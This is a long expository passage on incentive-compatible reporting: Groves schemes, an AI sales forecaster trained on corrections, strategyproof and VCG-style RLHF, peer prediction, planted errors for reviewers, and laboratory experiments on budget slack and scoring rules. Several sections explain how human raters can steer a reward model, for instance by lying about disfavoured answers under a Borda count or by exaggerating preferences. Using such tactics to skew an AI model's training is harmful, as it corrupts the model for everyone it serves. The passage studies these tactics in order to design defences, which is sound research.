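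This guarantee holds only when managers act alone. If South's manager agrees to report nothing, North's deduction falls to $30,000, and the two have $10,000 to share. The company still makes the right decision in that case, but it may not when the divisions share a benefit. Suppose a research programme costs $100,000 and is worth $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 to the three divisions. Headquarters should reject it, because the total benefit is only $60,000. But if North and South agree to claim $100,000 each, headquarters approves it. It would have approved the programme with only one of the two inflated claims, so neither claim changed the decision and neither manager faces a deduction.

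Groves and Loeb also leave out effort. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* asks of much of this literature why managers would lie at all. If they don't care who gets the budget, headquarters can just ask them. Companies usually tie a manager's pay to her division's profit because they want her to work hard, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* includes effort and finds that a modified Groves scheme still works if nothing is uncertain. Giving every manager a share of total profit is simpler and also supports honesty when effort is no burden to managers, but it generally fails when effort is a burden.

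### Correcting an AI forecaster

The company in the running example could treat its assistant's draft as the tentative target and the representative's correction as her promise. The draft is 100 units, and she expects to sell 120. With rates of $20, $40 and $60, if she sells 120, she earns $400 above the tentative bonus by leaving the draft alone, $800 by correcting it to 120, and only $300 by cutting it to 95. The extra $400 for correcting the draft gives her a reason to tell the company about the hospital order.

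The company would have to remember that the target she promises can differ from the sales she expects on average. Suppose she will sell 130 units if the hospital orders and 90 if it doesn't, and she thinks there is a 70% chance of an order. She expects to sell 118 on average, but these rates make 130 her best promise, as they would even if the chance were 51%. An assistant that treated her promises as averages would learn to forecast too high. If the company wants the probability, it should ask for it separately and pay her for it using a scoring rule.

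The company creates a more serious problem if it trains the assistant on her corrections, because the next draft is also her next tentative target. Suppose she can sell 120 units every quarter, and training moves each new draft halfway toward her last correction. The table compares her running total of bonus above the tentative level if she corrects every draft honestly and if she leaves every draft unchanged.

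| Quarter | Draft if she is honest | Total if she is honest | Total if she says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $800 | $400 |
| 2 | 110 | $1,200 | $800 |
| 3 | 115 | $1,400 | $1,200 |
| 4 | 117.5 | $1,500 | $1,600 |

By the fourth quarter, she would have earned more by staying silent than by being honest. She can never earn more than $1,600 in total from honesty, however long she stays, while she would keep earning $400 a quarter from silence. The retraining has become a ratchet, even if no manager ever decides to raise her target.

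The company can avoid this by separating the two uses of the draft. It could write the tentative targets for the next few years into her contract and let the assistant learn from her corrections as fast as it can. Honesty would then earn her $800 every quarter. But the company would have to keep paying for information the assistant already had, and it would be tempted to reopen the contract. She could at least see whether the company had kept to the numbers in her contract, whereas she could not check a promise that her corrections would not affect her target.

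Using other territories' results to set her target is less reliable here than in the travel company. All the representatives share one assistant, so each honest correction she makes may raise her colleagues' drafts. If those drafts are also targets, the representatives all have an interest in leaving them low, and an agreement to say nothing would be even easier to keep than the one between North and South.

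Asking for reasons would reduce some of the damage. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom (2018) recalls taking a computer model's production plan to a factory and explaining the reasons for it so that he could find out what the model was missing. He also tried to improve the incentives around investment planning, which he calls a failure. If the representative notes that she raised the forecast because of a single hospital order, a colleague can check the order and the developers can stop the assistant from predicting another one every quarter.

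All these schemes assume that the bonus is the reason she might distort her forecast. If she thinks she will lose her job once the assistant is good enough, an extra $400 a quarter for honest corrections is small compensation for losing her salary sooner.

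## Theory and simulation: raters who want to steer a trained model

A representative who fears for her job has a stake in what the assistant learns. So does a copywriter who wants it to write longer letters. A campaigner who rates a public chatbot's answers may want them to reflect her politics. Each rating gives these people a little influence over the model, and they can often gain more by rating dishonestly.

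### Averages and medians

Suppose five employees each say how formal the assistant's letters should be, and the company trains the assistant to match the average. They want scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, so the average is 5.2 if they report honestly. If the employee who wants 9 reports 20 instead, the average rises to 7.4. She could get the 9 she wants by reporting 28.

If the company uses the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating. The median is 5 whether she reports 9, 20 or 28. She could change it only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from what she wants. With the median, reporting honestly is the best choice for anyone who wants the result as close as possible to her own score, a finding that goes back to Hervé Moulin in 1980.

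The company could instead keep averaging the scores but cap the scale at 10, so her exaggeration would raise the average only to 5.4. But if all five employees know how the company combines the scores, her colleagues will exaggerate too. Those who want 2 and 4 will report 0, those who want 6 and 9 will report 10, and the one in the middle will report 5. The resulting average of 5 is a reasonable compromise, but the company has learned very little about what four of them want.

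The median limits the influence of a few people with unusual motives, but also of a few people with unusual knowledge. The employee who said 9 may be the only one who knows that a regulator objects to informal letters, yet her 9 moves the median no further than a 6 would. The median also doesn't protect against a motive that most raters share. If all five take two points off their scores to protect the same jobs, the median falls by two points.

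### Why RLHF can reward exaggeration

In RLHF, raters usually choose between two answers instead of giving scores, but the reward model still has to combine their choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if the data cover every pair of answers equally, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

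This gives raters a reason to lie about answers they don't care about. Suppose three raters prefer letter style A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins. The two who like B can change the result by pretending to prefer C to A.

| Style | Borda count if all are honest | Borda count if two raters lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

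The two raters told the truth about A and B, so a company that checked those comparisons would find nothing wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer. This helps show where raters disagree, but it can't show whether the disagreement is honest.

Raters need to know a lot to carry out this plan, including which answers are popular and how the company combines the votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likewise describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". A rater who sees a random stream of answers may never work it out.

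Exaggerating a preference takes less knowledge. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard assumption that raters choose somewhat at random, picking an answer more often the more strongly they prefer it. An honest rater with a mild preference for formal letters might choose the formal one 60% of the time. If each of her four colleagues chooses it 30% of the time, it is chosen in 36% of the pooled comparisons. If she picks it every time, that rises to 44%. No single choice reveals the exaggeration, because she does prefer formal letters. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, exaggerating always benefits the rater, and exaggerating more always benefits her more.

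Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal for raters who already choose the answer they prefer every time, because they have no room to exaggerate. This is compatible with the example in which two raters lied about style C, because the two results assume different uses of the trained model. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model keeps choosing between pairs of answers, in proportions that on average match the raters' choices, so a false vote for C over A produces more letters in a style the voter dislikes. In the Borda example, the developer looks for the single highest-scoring style. Nobody receives a letter in style C, so the lie does not harm the voter. Reinforcement learning is more like this search when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak.

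### What strategyproof RLHF costs

A method is strategyproof if honesty is each rater's best choice whatever the others do, which is the strict version of incentive compatibility. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what it would take to give RLHF this property. In the paper's setup, each of k raters compares n pairs of answers. A rater's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's measurable features, but she can rate as if her weights were different. The developer wants the model that gives the raters the highest average satisfaction, on the assumption that they represent the people the model should serve.

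One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. In a version about letters, style A scores 0.5 for persuasiveness and 0.5 for accuracy, while style B scores 0.75 for persuasiveness and 0 for accuracy. The sales representative cares only about persuasiveness, and a compliance officer cares only about accuracy. If both are honest, A wins with a total satisfaction of 1 to B's 0.75, and the representative's satisfaction is 0.5. If she instead pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes persuasiveness, her reported satisfaction with A drops to 0. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and her actual satisfaction rises to 0.75.

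A single rater can do much more damage than this. Suppose she very slightly prefers a style that everyone else finds useless, and that style happens to come with blue headings, which nobody cares about. If she claims to care enormously about blue headings, a method that averages the raters' weights may choose that style. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one rater can eliminate almost all of the group's satisfaction this way, for a tiny gain of her own.

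If raters' preferences can take any form, preventing such lies can greatly reduce the raters' total satisfaction. For every strategyproof method with k raters, there is some case in which that total is at most about 1/k of what it could have been, no matter how much data is collected. With ten raters, that is about a tenth.

The proof treats training as an election in which the candidates are possible models. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that can elect three or more candidates must let one voter decide every election. That voter may slightly prefer a model that is useless to everyone else over one that is almost perfect for all k raters. Electing her favourite then gives the raters a total utility of 1 instead of nearly k. Choosing the deciding voter at random does not improve the bound.

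Cases this bad may be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated what would happen if a model followed a randomly chosen rater. This rule is strategyproof because a rater's answers matter only when she is chosen. They used real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, with 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data. The rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable satisfaction. But they estimated preferences from existing choices, so the calculation doesn't test whether anyone would lie under one rule and tell the truth under another.

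### A median for trained models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own bound by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently. In their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), the developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, each median has a range of possible values, and the developer trains the model that does best under the least favourable values in those ranges.

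If the features are independent and the estimates are exact, only the sign of each median weight matters. The developer makes letters as formal as possible if the median weight on formality is positive, and as informal as possible if it is negative. A rater who likes formality can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating how much she likes it. But if formal letters are always longer, a rater who likes formality and dislikes length may get more formality by hiding her dislike of length, so the guarantee no longer holds.

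The developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, and the errors leave raters some incentive to lie. The most a rater can gain is proportional to

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κ depends on how well her comparisons cover the models the developer might train. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Leaving out κ and some slowly growing terms, the loss of average satisfaction is at most proportional to a sum of two terms:

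√(d/k) and k√(d/n).

Adding raters shrinks √(d/k) but increases k√(d/n). If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep k√(d/n) from growing, or eight times as many in total. These are upper limits with unspecified constants, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many comparisons to buy.

The improvement with more raters also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of raters give formality a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. The average is +1, but with enough raters the median is −1, so the developer makes the letters informal even though total satisfaction would be higher if they were formal. The March 2025 version of the paper contains theorems but no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how often real features or opinions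 fit these assumptions.

Even if the assumptions held exactly, the method would only get raters to report what they want. A representative who wants an assistant too weak to replace her would honestly rate weak answers highly, and her rating would count toward the median like anyone else's. That is a problem if the company wants to learn what she knows rather than what she wants, because strategyproofness doesn't separate the two.

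### Charging raters for influence

The developer can charge a rater for her influence instead of limiting it. Haoran Sun and colleagues did this in 2024 for models that learn from several participants' reward models, using what Rawat calls a VCG-style mechanism. VCG generalizes the scheme Clarke and Groves devised for shared projects, in which each person pays for the harm her report does to the others.

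The two letter styles show how this would work if each 0.1 of satisfaction were worth $100. Style A is worth $500 each to the representative and the compliance officer, while B is worth $750 to her and nothing to him. If she is honest, the company chooses A. It would have chosen A without her, so she pays nothing and gets $500 of value. If she pretends that A is worthless to her, the company chooses B and charges her the $500 that the officer loses. This leaves her with $250, half of what she would get by being honest.

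The officer has to pay $250 when both are honest, because his report stops the company from choosing B. Annotators expect to be paid, so the company would have to add a fixed fee that covers such charges. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, so their method avoids them.

The charges also don't remove a rater's stake in the outcome. Suppose a better assistant would be worth $150,000 to the representative's colleagues but would cost her a job worth $200,000. She could truthfully report that loss, pay $150,000 and keep the weaker assistant. The mechanism would be working as designed, since her loss is larger than her colleagues' gain. In practice she probably couldn't afford the charge, and the company still wouldn't know whether her corrections were accurate.

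### Giving accurate raters more weight

A company can reward accurate raters with influence instead of money if it eventually learns the truth. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes changing each rater's weight over time, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) develops the idea for navigation apps. In each round, drivers report how likely it is that one of two answers about traffic is right. The app takes a weighted average of their reports and uses it to fine-tune a language model. Once the actual traffic is known, the app adjusts each driver's weight according to her accuracy.

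This can make honesty worthwhile. In a simple version, a driver loses weight in proportion to the squared error of her report. An honest report then maximises her expected influence in the next round, for the same reason that it maximises her expected pay under the squared-error scoring rule.

Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism keeps workers truthful and that its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Regret is the extra error compared with relying on the most accurate worker from the start. If regret equaled the square root, it would average 0.1 per round over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. They also report that the mechanism outperformed other methods when they fine-tuned models on real-world datasets, but existing datasets can't show how people would answer if they knew the new rule.

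Their theorems also assume that workers want influence or payment for its own sake. A driver might instead want the app to send traffic away from her own street. She can report accurately on a hundred other streets to build up her weight in the mechanism, then use that weight to lie about her own. The mechanism will reduce her weight afterwards, but she may think the lie was worth it.

Workers in Hao and Duan's 2024 model would misreport under a median, unlike those in Moulin's, because they want something different. The five employees wanted the final score to be close to their own, whereas Hao and Duan's workers want the company to adopt their own report. An employee's honest 9 has no chance of being the median, so she reports a score closer to 5, and so does everyone else. Which rule keeps people honest depends on what they want, which a company may not know.

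Accuracy weighting also needs a known truth to check reports against. Hao and Duan suggest checking traffic reports against delayed data from California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors, but there is no such measurement for whether a letter is too formal. Regret compares the result with the best worker, so it can be low even if all the workers slant their reports the same way.

### Peer prediction

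Peer prediction pays raters according to one another's answers and is meant to work without known correct answers. Rawat traces it to methods from 2004 and 2005, including Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. In a basic version, two raters read the same letter separately, and each says whether it is fine or faulty. Suppose half of all letters are fine, and a careful rater judges any letter correctly 80% of the time.

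The company first turns one rater's answer into a forecast of whether her colleague will call the letter fine. If she thinks a letter is fine, there is an 80% chance that it is. The chance that her colleague will also call it fine is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If she thinks the letter is faulty, that chance is 32%. The company therefore records 68% when she answers "fine" and 32% when she answers "faulty".

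It then waits for her colleague's answer and pays her up to $10 for the accuracy of the forecast, using the squared-error rule. She gets $8.98 if the two answers agree and $5.38 if they don't. If she thinks the letter is fine, she earns an average of $7.82 by saying so and $6.53 by saying "faulty". She therefore earns more by telling the truth, provided she expects her colleague to tell the truth too.

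That condition makes the scheme vulnerable to a shared motive. Suppose both raters want the company to check more letters because checking is part of their jobs. If each expects the other to call every letter faulty, each does best by doing the same. They then agree every time and earn $8.98 a letter, more than they would earn by being honest. They needn't discuss it, because each can guess what the other wants. The company may mistake their perfect agreement for reliability.

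A rater with a stake may lie even if her colleague is honest. Calling a fine letter faulty costs her only $1.30 on average, so she will do it if each extra fault she reports is worth $2 to her in job security. The company could raise the payments, but that would also raise what the two raters can earn by always agreeing.

More elaborate versions of peer prediction reduce the reward for giving the same answer to everything. They still pay raters only for how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so they can't correct a motivated belief that the raters share. If two raters have sincerely come to see faults in good letters, each is right to predict that the other will see them too. Peer prediction suits raters who have no common interest in the answer and mainly need a reason to pay attention.

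### Paying people to check work that is nearly always right

Inattention becomes a larger problem as AI systems improve. Many annotators now review an AI system's answer instead of writing their own, and they can submit it without reading it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study how much it costs to prevent this. The reviewers they consider don't care what the answer is and only want to save effort.

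Suppose the AI system's answer is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability e. In a simple case that Yin and colleagues use, this effort costs her e²/2 dollars. If the company pays her R dollars for every correct item, more effort raises her pay only when the AI system is wrong, so she chooses e = pR. To get her to catch half the errors, the company has to pay R = 0.5/p.

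| AI error rate | Pay per correct item needed to catch half the errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5 |
| 1% | $50 |
| 0.1% | $500 |

The effort costs her only 12.5 cents an item. But if just 0.1% of the answers are wrong, she would be paid almost as much for submitting them all unread.

Yin and colleagues prove that the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p when pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers care only about average pay. For any payment rule based only on accuracy, including spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers, the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly. The model doesn't allow negative payments, so the company can't recover the money by charging reviewers for their mistakes.

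Their solution is to plant errors. With probability ρ, the company replaces the AI system's answer with one it knows is wrong, and it pays the reviewer a bonus b for correcting it. If reviewers can't tell planted errors from ordinary items, their effort depends on ρ and b and no longer on p. In the simple case, planting errors in 5% of items and paying $10 for each correction gives e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The reviewer again catches half of all errors, and the bonuses cost the company an average of 25 cents an item, however accurate the AI system becomes.

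The guarantee is a theorem about rational reviewers. In experiments, Yin and colleagues compare ways of dividing a labelling budget and find that their method gives a better trade-off between cost and error than standard ones. In practice, the method depends heavily on making the planted errors look natural. The company can insert errors into the AI system's answers, which is easy to do at scale, or reuse mistakes reviewers have already caught, which are more realistic but limited in number. Either way, the company must know the right answers, which is hard if only the reviewer has the expertise to supply them.

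Planted errors reward attention, but an attentive reviewer may still be biased. An employee who wants a model released could correct every planted mistake in its test results and then describe an ambiguous result as harmless. The company can't plant ambiguous results as tests, because nobody knows the right answer to them. It could plant clear-cut errors, some that make the model look safer than it is and some that make it look more dangerous. If she catches far more of the errors that make it look dangerous, her stake in the release is probably affecting her work. But if she can recognise planted items, she will be careful with those and slant the rest.

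### Raters with no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no real preference to report, especially on questions about values, although every method for steering-proof training assumes that they do. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, which found that on several issues people gave almost random answers when asked the same question months apart. Other people make up a preference on the spot, and rewording the question can change their answer. Some raters have firm preferences but interpret the question differently, so "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another.

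A strategyproof method removes a rater's reason to hide her preferences. But if her honest answer depends on which option she saw first, the developer learns little from it about what she values. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm would still estimate weights for her and include them in the median.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim this of all ratings. Many raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and the researchers accept that choosing A over B 75% of the time can express a real but weak preference. They suggest repeating some questions in later sessions, rewording others and randomising the order of answers, so that developers can give less weight to raters whose answers change for no good reason. Their evidence comes from real annotators, unlike that in most work on strategic raters.

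These checks don't detect strategic raters, and filtering on consistency could give them more influence. The honest rater who chooses formal letters 60% of the time will give the same answer to a repeated question only 52% of the time, if her two choices are independent. A rater who exaggerates the same mild preference will choose the formal letter every time and pass the consistency check.

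## Laboratory experiments on paying for truthful reports

Schemes that pay for honesty assume that people work out which report will earn them the most and give it. An experimenter can test this by telling someone a fact, giving her a reason to misreport it and comparing her report with the fact. People tell the truth more often than this assumption predicts when lying would earn them more, but they also sometimes misreport when the truth would earn them the most.

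### Truth-inducing pay and slack

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) ran an early test in which participants acted as subordinates, did a production task and helped set their own targets. Some were paid under a scheme that rewarded them for getting an easy target, and others under a truth-inducing scheme, which, like the Soviet bonus, is meant to reward an accurate target. The experimenters also varied whether the superior knew how much the subordinate could produce.

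Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when only the subordinate knew, but did not differ significantly between the two schemes when the superior also knew. A company therefore has little reason to use such a scheme for sales it can predict from its own order book, but it may need one to learn about the hospital order. The scheme's effect on output also depended on who knew what, so a company that looked only at slack could miss a change in output.

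Social pressure may explain why the scheme made no difference when the superior was informed, since a person who asks for an easy target looks dishonest to a superior who knows it is easy. Young (1985) had already found that social pressure affects misreporting, in an experiment on private information and risk aversion.

Caution can also lower a worker's target, so Waller (1988), in *Slack in participative budgeting*, studied the pay scheme and risk preferences together. Chow, Cooper and Haddad (1991) extended the research to several periods, over which targets could ratchet upward. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, point out that participants in the experiments by Young, by Waller and by Chow, Cooper and Haddad departed significantly from strict self-interest.

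Research published in leading journals up to early 2018 supports the main result that people build less slack into their budgets under truth-inducing pay than under pay that rewards easy targets. Private information generally increases slack, though by how much depends on factors such as the company's information systems. Concern for fairness and reputation reduces slack, but ethical concerns do not. Letting people help set their budgets can create or reduce slack.

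### Partial honesty

Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser (2001) removed the reward for honesty. In their "trust contract", a manager knows what production will cost and asks headquarters for the money. Headquarters pays whatever she requests, within a known range, and never learns the true cost. She keeps whatever production doesn't use, so a manager who cares only about money will always ask for the maximum. Many participants asked for less.

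They measured honesty as the share of the possible padding that a manager leaves unclaimed:

honesty = 1 − (request − true cost)/(maximum − true cost).

If the true cost is 4,500, the maximum is 6,000 and a manager requests 5,100, her honesty score is 0.6. A manager who requests the true cost scores 1, and one who requests the maximum scores 0.

When managers are partly honest, a company can learn something just by asking them, but their answers are harder to correct. A request for 5,100 might come from an honest manager whose costs are 5,100, from a manager with an honesty of 0.6 whose costs are 4,500, or from one with an honesty of 0.45 whose costs are 4,000. Headquarters can't work backwards from the request to the true cost, because managers don't all pad by the same share.

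Some of this honesty comes from wanting to look honest. In *Honest Lies*, participants predicted die rolls under a scoring rule and then reported the rolls themselves. They could have earned more by adjusting their predictions to fit the rolls they planned to report. Few did so, although many clearly lied about the rolls. The paper concludes that 95% of participants would give up some money to look honest, but only 44% had an intrinsic preference for being honest. Someone who wants to look honest may cheat only where others can't check her. A company that pays the representative for the accuracy of her forecast should therefore get the sales figures from someone else.

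*Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* found that participants reported less truthfully as incentive pay became stronger. Having honest peers made them more truthful, but this effect was weaker when incentives were strong. The effectiveness of audits made no significant difference.

A manager's treatment of employees can affect how honestly they report, even on unrelated matters. Behrend, Weißenberger and Bauch (2026), in *A boo is louder than a cheer*, put participants in groups of two employees and a manager. Each employee came up with a creative idea, and the manager accepted one and rejected the other. The employees then did a routine task that gave them private information, which they could profit from misreporting. Employees whose ideas were rejected without explanation misreported more than those whose ideas were accepted, and an explanation reduced the difference.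 An AI developer that ignores its overseers' suggestions may therefore get worse feedback from them on other matters, and explaining a refusal costs much less than offsetting a large stake.

### When colleagues share the gain

Under the trust contract, a lie benefits only the person who tells it. Many overseers share their stake with colleagues, for instance when a whole team expects to lose its jobs or all of a company's employees own stock. Church and colleagues tested whether sharing the benefit makes people more willing to misreport.

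Their first experiment involved 174 undergraduates at the Georgia Institute of Technology, paired as managers and assistants. In each of six rounds, the manager learned a production cost between 4,000 and 6,000 units of an experimental currency and requested a budget from an imaginary headquarters. Some managers kept all the padding, while others split it equally with their assistants. The experimenters adjusted the exchange rate so that a manager personally earned 83 cents for every 100 units of padding either way.

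Managers who kept all the gains for themselves padded their budgets by 975 units on average and had an honesty score of 0.19. Those who shared the gains padded their budgets by 1,093 units and scored 0.10. The difference is modest. Church and colleagues report it as significant on a one-sided test, but it would have missed the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. Even the managers who didn't share took about four-fifths of the padding available to them, so partial honesty can still leave most of the padding in place.

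The managers' beliefs suggest why sharing might matter. Of the 44 managers who shared the padding, 43 thought their assistants wanted an inflated budget, compared with 3 of the 43 who kept it all. Telling the assistant both the true cost and the request made no significant difference, whether or not the pair shared the money.

Generosity is another possible explanation, so the researchers let 23 more managers choose between splitting the padding equally and keeping 80% of it. The managers kept 80% in 78% of cases. This result fits better with Church and colleagues' view that the colleague's benefit mainly serves as an excuse.

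A second experiment, with 90 undergraduates at Georgia State University, removed the excuse. Each assistant first said how much the manager should inflate the budget. Some managers saw their assistant's answer before making their only request. The true cost was 4,743.

| What the manager knew about the assistant | Average padding | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted an honest budget | 473 | 0.62 |
| Wanted an inflated budget | 970 | 0.23 |
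| Nothing | 939 | 0.25 |

There were only about 15 managers in each group, but the effect is large. Managers who knew nothing behaved much like those whose assistants wanted padding, which suggests they assumed their own assistants wanted padding too. But 17 of the 45 assistants chose the most honest answer available, even though padding would have earned them money.

An AI developer could apply this cheaply by anonymously asking staff whether they want release assessments to be accurate even when accuracy costs them money, and then telling the assessors the results. If most staff say yes, an assessor can no longer tell herself that she is slanting her assessment for her colleagues' sake. If most say no, the experiment suggests that telling her does little harm, because she probably assumed so already.

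### Penalties for wrong sales forecasts

Salespeople tend to forecast high when their company bases production on their forecasts and pays them for each unit sold, because they want plenty of stock. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker, 2017) tested whether penalties for forecast errors could prevent this.

In the main experiment, 64 students in Cologne took part, half playing a sales department and half an operations department. In each round, the sales player learned expected demand, which averaged 100 units and had a standard deviation of 30. She sent a forecast to an operations player, who chose how much to order. Actual demand then differed from expected demand by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 30. The operations player lost 10 points for each unit ordered too many or too few. The sales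 player earned a bonus for each unit sold and, in most versions, paid a penalty for each unit by which her forecast was wrong. Each student played four pay schemes for eight rounds each and earned about €21 on average.

The table shows six of the eight schemes. The prediction is for players who care only about money.

| Sales bonus per unit | Penalty per unit too high | Penalty per unit too low | Predicted exaggeration | Actual exaggeration | Operations' expected loss |
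|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | No reliable forecast | 40.7 | 374 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 44.0 | 6.9 | 280 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20.2 | 3.9 | 267 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 285 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 15.7 | −8.4 | 288 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | −16.7 | 298 |

Without penalties, sales players exaggerated by about 41 units. Their forecasts were still somewhat informative, with a correlation of 0.56 with expected demand, and operations players subtracted about 39 units on average to correct for the exaggeration. But the exaggeration varied so much from one forecast to the next that this correction worked badly. An operations player who ignored every forecast and always ordered 100 units would expect to lose about 339 points, less than the 374 that players lost by using the forecasts.

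Modest penalties helped much more than the money-only prediction implied. To see why, suppose the bonus is 10 and the operations player trusts the forecast. Adding one unit to an honest forecast makes him order one more, which she sells about half the time, so she gains 5 points on average. The extra unit also increases her penalty if demand turns out lower than her forecast and reduces it if demand turns out higher. Each happens half the time, so the cost to her is

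(penalty for too high − penalty for too low)/2.

If she cares only about money, she does best by reporting honestly when this equals 5, as it does with penalties of 10 and 0. But the students who faced those penalties forecast almost 17 units too low. Scheele estimates that, on average, they weighted a point of forecast penalty 3.6 times as heavily as a point of sales bonus, and that each unit of distortion felt like losing another 1.8 points.

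With these estimates, an average player is honest if the two sides of her calculation differ by no more than her dislike of lying. When the bonus is 10, the penalty for forecasting too high must therefore exceed the penalty for forecasting too low by about 1.8 to 3.8 points. Penalties of 6 and 4 meet this condition, and they produced the smallest average error in the table. Scheele estimated these weights from the same experiment, so some agreement is to be expected. However, the later journal article of the same title reports another experiment with new participants and pay schemes, and Scheele concludes that the approach can produce forecasts close to the truth.

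The University of Cologne's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* says that heavier penalties for forecasting too high gave the best results, but that depends on the measure. Equal penalties of 10 produced slightly exaggerated forecasts, but the forecasts varied less and the operations players lost least. Unequal penalties have the advantage that they can be smaller. With the same bonus of 10, sales players expected to earn 734 points under penalties of 6 and 4, and 621 under two penalties of 10. A company that chose the harsher scheme might have to raise basic pay to keep its salespeople. Different students played the two schemes, so differences between the students could also explain some of the difference in results.

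For the representative who wants a low quota, the heavier penalty should be for forecasting too low. Suppose she earns $10 for every unit above her quota and the company sets the quota equal to her forecast. Lowering an honest forecast by one unit then gains her about $5. Penalties of $6 for forecasting too high and $4 for forecasting too low would add another $1 to that gain. Swapping the penalties would instead cost her $1 for each unit she took off, and that cost would feel larger if she hated penalties as much as the students did.

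In AI evaluation, an employee who wants a model released has a reason to understate its risks, so the developer should penalize estimates more heavily when they turn out too low. A worker who fears that the model will replace her may overstate its errors, so the heavier penalty should be for estimates that turn out too high. If the developer can't tell which bias an overseer has, equal penalties are safer because they discourage both.

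### Explaining a scoring rule can make reports worse

Cautious forecasters can distort their answers under a scoring rule that pays in money, so the binarized scoring rule pays in chances to win a fixed prize. If someone reports a probability q, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report the probability she believes, whatever her attitude to risk.

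*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the rule on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the experimenters told participants the probability that it was red. Participants then reported how likely they thought red was, with $8 at stake. In the part discussed here, they had no other evidence, so they only had to repeat the number they had been given.

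All participants were told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw exactly how each report would change their chances. A second group saw the same information and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. A third group saw none of the numbers. Each group had about 60 people, and each did the task ten times.

| Information about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true probability was not 50% |
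|---|---|---|
| Full numbers | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full numbers and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. These reports missed the true figure by about 17 percentage points on average. In the group shown the full numbers, false reports tended to lean toward 50%.

The chances of winning may explain this. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance can report 80% and have a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she reports 70%, those chances become 91% and 51%. Her overall chance falls from 84% to 83% because red is four times as likely as blue, but giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks like a good deal. Some participants said afterwards that they had stuck to 50% because it gave them a 75% chance whichever urn came up.

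Danz and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the incentives caused the false reports. In the first, participants began without the numbers but saw after each round what chances their reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the second, participants chose directly among the pairs of chances, without being asked to report a belief, and a large majority failed to choose the best pair.

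Errors of this kind can change a conclusion. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition without showing the payment numbers, they found, like the original study, that men were more overconfident than women and that this helped explain why men competed more. When they showed the numbers, the confidence gap disappeared. A pull toward 50% could matter even more for rare dangers. Reporting 11% instead of 1% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. If a developer blocked any model with a risk of serious misuse above 10%, that error would block a model its overseer considered very safe.

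*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review of experiments, concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs have incentives that discourage truthful answers in practice. This doesn't justify asking without payment, because in the earlier research it cites, paying outperformed not paying, and rules designed to reward honesty outperformed other payments.

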